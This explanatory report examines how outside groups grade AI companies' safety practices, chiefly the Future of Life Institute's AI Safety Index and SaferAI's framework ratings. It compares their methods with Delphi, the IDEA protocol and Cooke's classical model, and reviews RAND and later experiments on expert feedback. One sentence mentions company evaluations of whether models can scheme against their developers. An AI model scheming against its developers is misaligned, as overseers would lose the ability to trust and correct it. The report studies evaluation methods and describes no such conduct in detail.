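# Structured Expert Elicitation for Grading AI Developers' Safety Practices: Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's Classical Model

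## How AI developers' safety practices are graded today

Structured expert elicitation means collecting and combining expert judgements by a written procedure fixed in advance. Organisations use it when they need a judgement on something that nobody can yet measure. In a Delphi study, the organisers send the same experts an anonymous questionnaire several times and show them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts give private estimates, hold a facilitated discussion and give private estimates again, and the organisers average the second set. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know.

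Outside organisations that grade AI companies on safety also rely mostly on expert judgement, but they use looser procedures. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The Institute published its first index in November 2024, and the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth. The press covers the grades widely. The news agency AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) presented the Summer edition as a safety ranking with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in first place. The trade site eWeek put the top grade in a headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

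### The grading step in the Summer 2026 Index

The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Most of the evidence came from documents the companies had published. A 35-question survey filled some of the gaps, though only five companies answered it.

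Staff then sorted the material under 37 indicators, such as watermarking or bug bounties, and grouped them into six domains. Risk assessment has six indicators, current harms has nine, and information sharing has ten. Safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability have four each. The resulting grading sheets are about 85 pages long, much of it dense tables.

Seven reviewers received the sheets. The Institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include machine-learning professors such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain, with a plus or minus if appropriate. Reviewers don't grade the individual indicators, which are collections of facts, but they decide how much each should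 count.

The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights within a domain because it believes experts should emphasize whatever they consider most critical. In the current harms domain, each reviewer must therefore decide how much weight to give four sets of safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, the record of serious incidents and military work. The Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although the evidence covered actual or alleged military ties at all nine companies. Readers cannot tell from the grades whether some reviewers also weighed it for other companies without saying so.

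The Institute assigns domains to reviewers by expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain. It does not publish who graded which domain or how many grades each score is based on. For the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Winter 2025), eight reviewers had ten days to submit grades, and a domain needed at least three grades to receive a score. The Institute's description of the Summer procedure does not give a closing date or a minimum number of grades.

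### From averages to letters

The Institute then converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Reviewers within a domain count equally, as do the domains, so the four existential-safety indicators together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

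The Winter edition printed domain scores to two decimals, so anyone can recalculate the overall scores from them. Anthropic's six domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74. Their average is 2.67, which matches the overall score that the Institute published. The Summer edition gives domain grades only as letters, so this check is no longer possible.

In the Summer edition, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The Institute gives each company the highest letter grade whose value on the scale its score has reached. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ even though it is much closer to a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below a C+, so it gets a C. DeepMind's 2.01 is a hundredth of a point above the minimum for a C. The last column of the table shows the letters that rounding to the nearest grade would have given.

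| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Letter on the scorecard | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
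| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Cutting off rather than rounding is a respectable convention, and all 48 domain grades in the Winter edition follow it. But rounding would change six of the nine letters. It would also change one of the edition's main findings, that three companies failed, because only Mistral would have failed.

The Institute's document gives two different grades for OpenAI's score of 2.28, the score closest to a grade cut-off. The scorecard shows a C, down from a C+ in the winter, but the results text gives a C+. Under the cut-off rule, the C is correct.

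OpenAI lost its C+ by falling 0.03 points, while DeepMind fell 0.07 and kept its C. One reviewer could easily cause a change of this size. If six reviewers graded OpenAI in some domain and one of them had given it a B instead of a C, the domain score would rise by a sixth of a point and the overall score by a thirty-sixth, or about 0.028, which is enough to restore the C+.

Two reviewers also left the panel between the two editions, and one joined. The Institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, on serious incidents and military use. A small drop could therefore reflect something OpenAI did, the new indicators, or the change in reviewers. The published figures do not separate these causes.

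### How much structure the Index already has

The Index has some structure. All reviewers work from the same sheets, so they do not have to rely on what they remember about a company. The sheets explain how Chinese regulation works, so that reviewers do not mistake a missing voluntary pledge for indifference, and they set out relevant provisions of European and American state law as background. Most indicators carry over from one edition to the next. Reviewers can explain their grades in writing, and the Institute quotes many of these comments anonymously in its findings.

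Each sheet also has a grading scale that describes absolute levels of practice, so that a company's grade should not depend on how its rivals do. For risk assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review. A B is for robust assessments with good validity and limited external review, a C is for partial assessments with uneven validity and little external input, and a D is for fragmented assessments with no external review. An F means no credible assessment. The description of each level also covers how well the company controls serious harms.

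These descriptions combine several qualities into one letter grade, but a company may be better at some than others. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong evaluations of whether its models can do AI research autonomously or scheme against their developers. Reviewers also faulted the company for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The first remark suggests a B or better and the second a C at best, but the scale has no rule for combining them. Anthropic's average grade was a C+.

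The Institute's methodology includes no step in which reviewers see each other's grades or reasons before the grades are averaged, and no second round in which they could revise. In elicitation terms, the Index averages first-round scores, the private scores that reviewers give before seeing anyone else's. The Institute says it collected grades from each reviewer, but does not say it kept them from conferring. It also does not describe testing reviewers on questions with known answers or checking whether a reviewer grades the same evidence the same way twice.

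The Institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, so the spread of the grades is missing too. Readers can't tell whether an average of 2.0 came from four Cs or from two As and two Fs. There are decent reasons for confidentiality in a small field where reviewers may work with, or be funded by, the people they grade. But a range or standard deviation for each score would still show how far the panel agreed, without attaching a name to any grade.

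Some disagreement is still visible in the comments. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave some weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies received an F in the domain. The reviewers differed on how to interpret a lack of evidence, and a discussion or a second round might have settled this, or at least shown how much it affected each grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges "an inherent tension" between letting experts weight indicators as they see fit and keeping grades consistent across panellists and domains.

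Structure is a matter of degree. The Index fixes the evidence, the form and the formula in advance, but leaves the experts' judgement almost entirely free. Delphi, IDEA and the classical model all add procedure to that judgement.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states, at least qualitatively, the maximum risk it will accept in each risk area.

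Each score takes one of seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that addresses it moderately, with important gaps, gets 50%. Each criterion has a fixed weight that reflects how important the researchers consider it. The criteria fall into four dimensions that count equally: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The rating's designers thus exercise, once and in public, the discretion that the Index gives to every reviewer. Critics who disagree with the weights can change them and recompute the result.

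One researcher scored the criteria in the first three dimensions and another scored the governance criteria. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency across companies and for sound reasoning, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal. For every score, the researchers published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, which total over 100,000 words.

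This makes an individual score far easier to contest than a grade in the Index. A company that objects to a 25% can find the sentence in its own policy that led to the score and argue about it. A company that objects to a C- has much less to dispute, because the grade is an average of confidential grades.

One weakness of the procedure is that the final score is one person's draft that others have checked. Someone who reads a score of 50% with a paragraph defending it may accept it, even if they would have given 25% on their own. Having several people score independently would have shown how often that happens. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators could disagree, especially on the line between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed", but they give no figure for the disagreement before the revisions, so SaferAI's readers can see all of the reasoning but not how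 much the evaluators differed. Stelling and colleagues also cite a 2024 proposal for a rubric that grades the same kind of document from A to F, which suggests a Delphi study as one way to apply it.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, one point behind Meta. The Index panel, however, ranked DeepMind above Meta in its safety-frameworks domain, giving DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

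This comparison is a poor test of whether the two sets of graders agree. SaferAI scored earlier versions of some of the policies. For Anthropic, it used a text from May 2025, while the Index reviewers had one from April 2026. Stelling and colleagues compared their ranking with an earlier edition of the Index that also put DeepMind ahead. They attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases that leave the company free to decide later. Where the rankings do agree, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence.

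### Terms for judging a grade

Several different things can be wrong with a grade, and a procedure that repairs one may leave the others untouched.

Reliability is the extent to which another reviewer or panel would give the same evidence the same grade. If a second group of seven experts read the June 2026 sheets and also gave OpenAI a C, that would be a sign of reliability. The Institute has not reported such an exercise, and comparing editions cannot replace it because the evidence changes along with the panel. There are well-established statistics for measuring agreement and for working out how many reviewers are needed for a reliable average.

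Validity is how far a grade measures what it is meant to measure. A high grade for risk assessment should mean that a company tests its models well, which is different from describing its tests at length. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also admits that it leaves out some important matters, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. SaferAI has a similar difficulty because a company can score well for promising an external audit and then choose a weak auditor. eWeek also questioned validity, noting that the panel's concern about military contracts is not evidence that military use by itself makes a model unsafe.

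A grade can be reliable without being valid. Seven reviewers who all reward thorough paperwork will agree with one another very nicely.

Reviewers are statistically independent if one reviewer's errors do not depend on another's. Averaging their scores helps because separate mistakes partly cancel, but it does not correct a mistake that everyone shares. If the staff who prepared the sheets overlooked a company's whistleblowing policy, all the reviewers of that domain would probably mark the company down. The Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) web page describes its panel as independent in another sense, meaning free from conflicts of interest. The reviewers may well be, but the Institute chooses the questions, and two of its ten information-sharing indicators record whether a company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the Institute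 had issued. SaferAI discloses a more serious potential conflict, having helped to write the framework of G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, which then came third of twelve with 24%.

Scale alignment means that reviewers use the same grade for the same level of practice. Two reviewers may agree that a company's testing is patchy and that outsiders had little part in it, yet one may give it a C and the other a D. When only some reviewers grade each domain, a harsh grader can lower every company's grades in the domains they cover. This leaves the ranking within each domain mostly unchanged but shifts the overall letter grades, which depend on absolute levels.

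Statistical calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the truth falls where the expert said it would. Suppose a reviewer makes many forecasts at 80%, including one that a company will publish a promised risk report on time. If the reviewer is well calibrated, about four in five of these forecasts come true. People who run grading panels often say "calibration" when they mean scale alignment, which obscures the fact that grades can't be tested for statistical calibration. An organiser can check whether the risk report came out on time, but a C+ for governance contains no probability, and no later event will show that the right grade was a B.

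## How Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol work

The AI Safety Index stops after first-round scoring. Delphi and IDEA start with such scores, and most of their later steps are meant to correct known weaknesses in individual and group judgment.

### The bomb study

Delphi comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force. In the early 1950s the Air Force sponsored Project Delphi, a RAND study on how to use expert opinion. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who ran it, wanted to know how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. According to Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, the experts had to choose targets as a Soviet planner would. The alternative was a computer model that RAND could barely have afforded, and its results would still have depended mostly on guesses about Soviet intelligence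 and policy.

The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* (Mukherjee, 2017) describes the procedure. The experts received production figures and target locations. Each then privately estimated how many 20-kiloton bombs, about the size of those dropped on Japan, would cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level. They answered five times, about a week apart, and saw a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

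The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, with a median of 200. By the fifth round they ranged from 167 to 360, with a median of 276. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2. The median rose by more than a third, so the experts had not simply converged on the initial median.

Nobody could check whether 276 was right. Mukherjee points out that the experts may have talked to one another during the week between rounds, which would have undone the anonymity, and that they could have agreed on a completely wrong number. RAND kept the 1951 report secret and released only an abridged version in 1962, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. A journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), then gave the aim as the "most reliable opinion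 consensus" of a group, and users of the method have argued about the word "consensus" ever since.

Most people outside defence first heard of Delphi through a 1964 RAND study of long-range trends. Its panellists suggested future developments in areas such as automation and space, then estimated the year by which each had a 50% chance of happening. Ten years later, Linstone and Turoff thought the number of Delphi studies might have reached 1,000.

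### What makes a study a Delphi

Conventional Delphi has four defining features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, explains them as remedies for the problems of committees.

Committees tend to adopt the opinion of whoever talks most, and Dalkey cites research that found no significant correlation between a member's influence and competence. In a Delphi study, experts therefore answer separately, and the organisers never say who gave which answer. Anonymity also makes it easier for experts to change their minds in a later round, whereas a reviewer who has defended a B in front of colleagues may be embarrassed to switch to a C.

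Committees also produce a lot of irrelevant or repetitive talk, which Dalkey calls noise. Delphi organisers filter it out by controlling what passes between the experts. They usually send round the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a four-questionnaire version in which experts whose answers fall outside that range have to defend or reconsider them. The organisers summarise the defences, collect counter-arguments and circulate those too.

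Asking outliers for reasons is a good way to find out what they know that others don't. It also makes dissent more work. An expert whose answer is far from the rest of the group's can avoid writing a justification by moving a little towards the middle, and a busy expert may well do so.

Finally, committees press their members to compromise. A Delphi panel never has to agree on a text, because the organisers report the median of the last round as the group's answer. Dalkey considered this a further protection against conformity.

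Controlled feedback gives the organisers considerable power, and Linstone and Turoff list several ways to misuse it. Organisers may write the questionnaire so tightly that experts can't raise anything the organisers hadn't thought of. They may summarise the answers badly, or fail to make sure that everyone reads the rating scale the same way. A Delphi on company grades would be prone to this last problem, called a lack of scale alignment. Two reviewers could receive the group's medians for several rounds without discovering that they mean different things by a C.

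Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, found that adding a relevant fact to feedback of the median and quartiles made answers more accurate, but telling respondents their own percentiles did not.

### When to stop

Many organisers repeat the rounds until the experts agree. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook, advises continuing until the group reaches "a satisfactory level of consensus". This can be reasonable, because whoever commissioned the study usually needs one answer, and wide disagreement in the first round may come from a misunderstanding that another questionnaire would clear up.

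Answers in a Delphi nearly always converge. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in RAND's experiments the spread usually narrowed with every round, mostly between the first and the second. An organiser who keeps adding rounds will therefore probably reach whatever level of agreement the plan requires, so reaching it is weak evidence of anything.

Agreement can also be misleading if dissenters drop out. Linstone and Turoff warn that this happens when organisers ignore disagreements and discourage the dissenters, which produces an "artificial consensus". Sackman, also at RAND, was much more critical. After examining about 150 Delphi studies, Sackman described their results in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it. Sackman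 admitted to having only suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and much of the critique was about careless questionnaires, which organisers can fix. But Sackman also asked whether a Delphi report should show the full spread of first-round answers, which is a fair question for any panel that publishes only its final figure.

In a 1967 paper, Dalkey wrote that organisers make no particular attempt to reach unanimity and that some spread of answers in the last round is normal. Organisers who take this view can fix the number of rounds in advance. More rounds do not always improve accuracy. In one small RAND experiment, the second-round answers were more accurate than the fourth-round ones, perhaps because the participants were tired.

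Another option is to end the rounds when the answers stop changing. Linstone and Turoff's book discusses stability as a measure of consensus. Suppose four reviewers give a company a B in two successive rounds and three give it a D both times. They have not agreed and probably won't. An organiser who used stability as the stopping rule would report the split at that point instead of sending out another questionnaire to seek consensus.

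### IDEA step by step

IDEA, a modified Delphi, grew out of the Australian government's requests for better advice on biosecurity. Its developers later tested the whole procedure in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues give detailed instructions in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. They write mainly for conservation scientists but recommend the protocol for other technical fields.

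The organisers first recruit 10 to 20 people. Age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well, so the main requirement is being able to understand the questions. The organisers also look for people who differ in age, gender, culture, education and specialism, hoping they will also think differently and not all make the same mistake. Adding members beyond 6 to 12 improves a group only slightly. The Index's panel of seven is within that range, though not all seven grade every domain.

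The next step is writing the questions. Each has to specify details such as the time, place and units, so that experts don't accidentally answer different questions. At least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the drafts. Hemming and colleagues want questions about facts, in the form of quantities or probabilities, and exclude value judgements. An example of a factual question is whether a company will publish a promised risk report by March. A safety grade fits this requirement badly, because whether the company's governance deserves a C depends partly on what a reviewer thinks good governance is.

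In the **Investigate** step, which follows an introductory meeting, the experts have about two weeks to research the questions and give private estimates. They may consult anyone except the other participants, which prevents groupthink and stops people from deferring to a senior colleague before they have formed a view. The organisers also hold back most background material until the first estimates are in, because people anchor on figures they have just seen, even irrelevant ones. A grading panel could copy this only in part, because reviewers have to read the evidence before they grade it. The organisers could still leave other raters' scores and the previous edition's grades out of the package.

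For a quantity, each expert answers four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the lower and upper limits before the best estimate is meant to prevent anchoring, because people who give a best estimate first tend to choose limits close to it. Starting with the extremes makes them consider what could make the value unusually low or high. Asking for "plausible" limits discourages useless answers, such as a probability between 0 and 1.

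The confidence question is meant to reduce overconfidence. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier research which found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and analysts adjusted the interval afterwards than when they were asked for an interval with a set chance, such as 80%, of containing the truth. The scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely to be outside the interval than inside it, which people rarely believe. Organisers leave out the confidence question when asking for the probability of a single event, since few people can say how sure they are of their own degree of belief.

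The analyst then rescales all the intervals to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If L is the lowest value, U the highest, B the best estimate, C the expert's confidence and S the common level, then:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

For example, an expert might estimate how many days after a model's release a company will publish its safety report. The expert gives a lowest value of 5 days, a highest of 60 and a best estimate of 20, with 50% confidence in that range. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best estimate by 80/50, or 1.6. The upper limit becomes 20 + 40 × 1.6, or 84 days, and the lower limit becomes 20 − 15 × 1.6, or −4 days. If the question rules out publication before the release, the analyst sets the lower limit to zero.

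This formula is crude, and the expert might not actually put 80% on the range from 0 to 84 days. Hemming and colleagues use it because it is easy to explain and only has to make the intervals comparable for the discussion. An expert who dislikes the stretched interval can change it in the second round.

**Discuss.** The organisers send out a graph showing the group average and each person's best estimate and rescaled interval under a codename. The codenames let people consider an estimate without knowing the rank of the person who made it. They protect anonymity less than a Delphi questionnaire does, because the discussion may take place in a workshop or on a call, where someone who argues hard for the outlying estimate more or less reveals that it is theirs.

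A facilitator picks out contrasting estimates and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. This pushes the experts to consider evidence against their own view, which people tend to neglect. It also shows where two experts have understood the question differently. The facilitator does not try to get the group to agree.

A 1967 RAND comparison of questionnaires with structured face-to-face meetings supported Dalkey's distrust of discussions. In the meetings, a randomly chosen leader listed the relevant information and possible approaches on a blackboard before the group settled on an answer. This structure did not prevent individuals from dominating, nor did it eliminate noise or pressure for consensus. IDEA's developers accept some of these risks so that experts can exchange information faster, but unlike RAND's groups, an IDEA group never has to settle on an answer during the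 discussion.

**Estimate.** Each expert gives a second private estimate. Experts unconvinced by the discussion can repeat their first answer without telling anyone, which limits the pressure to conform.

In the Aggregate step, the analyst averages the experts' lowest values, highest values and best estimates separately, giving each expert equal weight. Using a fixed formula stops the organisers, or the most forceful participant, from deciding what the group thinks. The analyst keeps outliers unless they are clearly impossible. Researchers still disagree about how best to combine intervals, and Hemming and colleagues acknowledge large re-analyses in which simply averaging the limits did badly. Some organisers instead weight experts by performance, as in Cooke's classical model.

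The final report shows each expert's second-round estimate next to the average, so readers can see how much disagreement is left.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a count of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert except one gave a best estimate of 0.5 or less, but the much higher estimate from the exception, codenamed LouLou, raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, LouLou and two others revised their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Most of the group had been about right from the start, so the main benefit was LouLou's correction. Taking the median instead of the average would have given 0.5 or less in the first round, without any discussion.

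Preparing an elicitation takes two weeks to four months, and one group then needs two to six weeks to answer at most 20 to 30 questions. The Index has 54 grades, one for each of nine companies in each of six domains. Under these guidelines, the Institute would have to divide the domains between groups or allow far more than the ten days it gave for the Winter edition.

### One grade through two rounds

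Suppose seven reviewers grade a company's risk assessment on the Index's scale, discuss their grades and then grade it again in private. The codenames and numbers here are invented.

| Reviewer | First grade | Second grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1.0 (D) | 1.7 (C-) |
| Birch | 1.7 (C-) | 2.0 (C) |
| Cedar | 2.0 (C) | 2.0 (C) |
| Elm | 2.0 (C) | 2.3 (C+) |
| Fir | 2.3 (C+) | 2.3 (C+) |
| Hazel | 3.0 (B) | 2.7 (B-) |
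| Oak | 3.3 (B+) | 2.7 (B-) |
| Mean | 2.19 | 2.24 |
| Standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The standard deviation, which measures how far the grades typically lie from their mean, has fallen by half. The mean has hardly moved, and under the Index's cut-off rule the company gets a C both times. The median, however, has risen from 2.0 to 2.3, so a Delphi organiser who reported medians would have raised the company from a C to a C+ on the same evidence.

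The discussion may have worked. Perhaps Ash overlooked a passage on page 60 of the grading sheets about an outside laboratory that tested the model before release, and Oak gave the company credit for that test without noticing that the company could veto publication of the results. If each told the others what they had missed and both revised, their second grades would rest on more evidence than their first.

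But the same table could come from a discussion in which nobody learned anything. Ash and Oak might see from the graph that they are the outliers, feel exposed and move towards the others. If every reviewer moved halfway to the first-round mean of 2.19 and picked the nearest grade, Ash would move from 1.0 to 1.59, a C-, and Oak from 3.3 to 2.74, a B-. This rule uses no evidence about the company, yet it gives the second grade in the table for six of the seven reviewers. The exception is Elm, who would get a C instead of the C+ in the table.

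The reviewers might also have converged without any discussion, just by thinking again. Dalkey describes a RAND experiment in which 23 people answered twenty factual questions, saw feedback and answered again. A control group of 11 answered the same questions twice with no feedback and no reminder of their first answers. The two groups converged by a similar amount on all but two questions. But in the feedback group, the middle half of the second answers lay within the middle half of the first on all twenty questions, compared with only thirteen in the control group. Dalkey concluded that rethinking was a major factor but that social pressure, shared information or both had also played a part.

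With grades, it is also possible that Ash and Oak agreed from the start about what the company does and disagreed only about what a C means. If the discussion settles that, their grades move closer together even though neither has learned anything new about the company. This makes the grade more reliable but not more valid, since the panel could just as easily have settled on a definition that is too lenient.

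On factual questions, researchers can at least partly separate these effects. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found that changes between rounds depended on how far a respondent was from both the group's median and the true answer. A grade has no true answer, so researchers can measure only the effect of distance from the median.

Organisers can still get better evidence than the spread by asking everyone who changes a grade to name the fact or argument responsible, then checking whether that fact is in the evidence. If Ash writes "page 60, outside testing" and Oak writes "moved closer to the group", readers can see that Ash cited evidence and Oak followed the other reviewers. Organisers can also have some reviewers grade twice without feedback, as RAND did, to see how much grades change on their own.

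Publishing both rounds would also help readers avoid two mistakes. One is to treat the narrower spread in the second round as greater precision. The usual formula for the standard error of a mean divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of reviewers, which gives 0.29 for the first round and 0.14 for the second. But the formula assumes that the reviewers' grades are statistically independent. That assumption fails in the second round because the reviewers have already seen and discussed one another's grades.

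The other mistake concerns panelists who drop out. Hemming and colleagues exclude anyone who leaves after the first round from the final average. If Ash quit after seeing the graph and nobody else changed a grade, the mean would rise from 2.19 to 2.38 and the standard deviation would fall from 0.78 to 0.63. The company would move up to a C+ and the panel would look more united because its harshest member had left.

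## Experiments on feedback, discussion and second estimates

Factual questions, unlike grades, have answers that can be looked up. Since the 1960s, researchers have used these questions to compare Delphi with ordinary meetings and with a plain average of first-round answers. The comparison with the plain average matters more for the AI Safety Index, which already uses such an average.

### RAND's student panels

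In 1968 Dalkey and colleagues at RAND paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers.

Combining the first-round answers already helped, because the median is always at least as close to the true figure as half the group is. If the true figure is above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further off, and the reverse holds if it is below. In the RAND data, the median's average error also kept falling as groups grew, up to 29 people, the largest size tested.

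The students then saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers and answered again. The new median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, further away on 51 and unchanged on 80. None of the eleven groups in this tally got worse on more questions than it improved on. But the improvement was small, as Dalkey admitted, and much less marked than the narrowing of the spread. When a group's first median was already very close to the truth, a second round on average made it worse.

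Dalkey ran two further experiments to test whether people would have improved just by thinking again. In one, students answered the same twenty questions a day later without any feedback. Nine medians improved and nine got worse. In the other, after a half-hour break, four improved and seven got worse. In a parallel group that did receive feedback, eight improved and five got worse. Dalkey concluded that rethinking alone did not help, and added that the groups without feedback improved once they received it in a third round. Only the half-hour group did, with nine medians improving and five getting worse, while the other group had six of each. The case for feedback is plausible but rests on rather few questions.

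Circulating people's reasons did not help either. In one experiment, students whose second answers lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to explain themselves, and everyone received a summary of the explanations. This group improved no more than a control group that saw only the statistics. Dalkey suspected that adding more opinions brings little benefit and that hard information might do better. A year later, RAND found that adding a relevant fact to the feedback did work better. A grading panel should probably expect more benefit from a reviewer who points out overlooked evidence than from one who explains the reasoning behind a grade.

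The RAND comparisons weakly favoured Delphi over face-to-face discussion. Ten graduate students answered half of twenty questions by questionnaire and half in structured meetings. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and the meetings seven times. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four. In a second experiment, 23 people first answered twice by questionnaire, and the median improved on eight questions and worsened on four. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered again. Nine medians improved and eight worsened, so the discussion produced almost no net improvement.

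Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell, who asked graduate students, some with business experience, to forecast 16 economic indices. The students using Delphi were more accurate than the others on 13 indices and less accurate on two. This is the most lopsided result in the RAND report, but the other students could use any method they liked, so it is hard to say which methods Delphi outperformed. Campbell then had the teams meet in person and agree on figures for some of the indices. The Delphi teams' forecasts got worse in seven of nine cases, while the other teams' forecasts improved in six of nine. Perhaps discussion helps people who have not yet compared their answers and harms those who have, but nine cases per group are too few to tell.

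### Delphi against averages, meetings and markets

Thirty years later, Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, tallied the results of the published experiments. Delphi groups did better than averages of individual answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

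Such a count weights all studies equally, regardless of their quality or the size of the difference they found. It also depends on which studies are included. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, removed two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which cut Delphi's lead over discussion groups to three to one. Delphi's twelve-to-two record against plain averages is decent evidence that it helps, but doesn't show how much. Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original in the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback they receive, and thought that a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better.

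Graefe and Armstrong measured the size of the effect in their own experiment. They randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and gave each group an hour to answer ten questions. Each question stated an old figure and asked for a newer one. For example, one gave the percentage of Americans who were 65 or over in 1900 (4.1%) and asked for the percentage in 2000. Accurate groups earned extra money.

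Eleven groups held ordinary meetings and eleven used a two-round Delphi on computers. Another eleven were nominal groups, whose members give private estimates, talk, and then give private estimates again, much as in IDEA. The last eleven traded contracts in a prediction market. The contracts pay out according to the right answer, and their final price is the group's estimate. The errors in the table are in percentage points.

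| Method | Average error | Improvement on members' own first estimates | Improvement on the plain average of those estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.54 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 3.10 | 0.41 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 3.05 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 | not measured | not measured |

Delphi's error was 22% lower than the meetings' error, but the differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. One question, on the percentage of children who are overweight, accounts for about 60% of Delphi's advantage over meetings. The meetings missed that answer by 14 points on average and the Delphi groups by about four. On a question about motor vehicle production, the meetings were closer by more than five points.

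The last two columns are more useful for anyone running a grading panel. Delphi's error was 3.6 points lower than a typical individual's, but about three of those points came from averaging alone. Feedback and a second round added roughly half a point. That gain was statistically significant, while the smaller gains for nominal groups and markets were not. The Index already averages its reviewers' grades, so it would have most of the available benefit if these proportions held for grades.

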